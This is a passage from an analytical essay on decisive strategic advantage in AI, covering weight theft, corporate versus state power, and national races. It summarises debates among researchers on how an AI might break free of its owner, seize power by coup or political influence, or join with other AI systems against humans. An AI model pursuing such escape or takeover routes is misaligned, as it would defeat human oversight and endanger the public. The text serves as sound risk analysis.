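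Theft is a greater danger to an AI developer than losing staff is to an ordinary firm. An engineer who leaves for a rival takes one person's knowledge, but a thief who copies a model's weights gets the equivalent of the whole workforce. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that current cybersecurity can't stop states from stealing models. A thief would still need enough chips to run the copies.

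An AI system can copy its software in minutes, but every copy needs chips and electricity, and making more chips takes factories like TSMC's and machines like ASML's. Even a very capable system that depended on them could be vulnerable to anyone who could turn off the power. To buy more computing power, it would need customers or a way to take people's money without their consent.

An AI system that broke free of its owner and acted for itself would also lose the legal protections that have kept many firms ahead. It couldn't enforce patents, as AT&T did, or rely on contracts, as Google did. To get the law's protection, it would have to accept the law's restraints, unless it were strong enough not to need that protection.

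If an AI did reach that position, it could stay there much longer than any firm has. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve a set of goals almost indefinitely. Human institutions change as their members die or change their minds. An AI could keep many exact copies of its goals, compare them and correct any errors. Finnveden and his colleagues think an institution run this way could last for millions of years or more. But they assume that it starts out with enough power to defend itself against every outside threat, so their argument doesn't explain how an AI would become dominant.

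### The distance between leading a market and overriding a government

A company with 90% of the AI market would be very rich, but its market share would only measure its sales relative to other AI companies. A government doesn't compete for those sales, but it can tax the company, arrest its executives, cut off its electricity or take over its data centres. In a comment on Grace's summary, Christiano wrote that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's.

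In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argued that an AI company powerful enough to impose even a limited policy on the world could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a company to take over the world in secret and how strongly governments would respond.

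In his review, Kokotajlo wrote that he imagined a company taking control of the US government through lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective, rather than fighting a war against it. By then, he thought, the company's own AI would probably have taken control of the company. Small groups have sometimes gained control of much larger ones. For example, Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each conquered an empire in the Americas after arriving with a few hundred men.

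Commenters on Grace's summary disagreed about whether the Spanish had a decisive advantage. European diseases killed enormous numbers of people, and many local groups fought on the Spanish side. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also find human allies, and might take over by advising one side in a war between people. This is a good reason not to judge the danger only by comparing budgets. But the empires that Cortés and Pizarro defeated knew almost nothing about their attackers, while governments today are watching AI companies closely.

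An AI takeover also wouldn't require any one developer to be far ahead, so a competitive market with five equal AI companies would be no protection against it. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will eventually seize power in something like a sudden coup. Kokotajlo has described a scenario in which many AI systems built by different organisations join together against humans.

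### Companies and countries

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree less about countries. According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress sped up. A state already has an army, a tax base and a legal right to command companies in its territory, so it would need much less from AI than a company would.

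Much of the recent debate is about national leads. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects arguments for expecting them to last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI rapidly improves itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that a country could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also accepts that a small American lead might compound into a much larger one. Unlike Bostrom's, its definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires that a country be able to keep its position indefinitely.

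*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) replies that America's advantages haven't produced a durable lead so far. Chinese models have stayed close even though the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. This is good evidence that money and chips alone don't guarantee a long lead, but weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's argument, which is about what happens after AI begins to speed up its own development.

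*Against racing to AGI* argues that a very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with today's AI, but not over one whose AI is only slightly behind. However fast AI progresses, a leader would therefore have to get several steps ahead and stay there while its rivals tried to steal its models.

A government that expected to lose its independence to the leading AI power within a year might also attack the leader's data centres now. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would increase the risk of war between great powers. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could reassure countries that fear losing their independence, such as by writing respect for their sovereignty into the specifications for its AI models. Market leaders rarely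 need to offer such assurances because, unlike a state that loses its independence, a company that loses its customers can close down or find another business.
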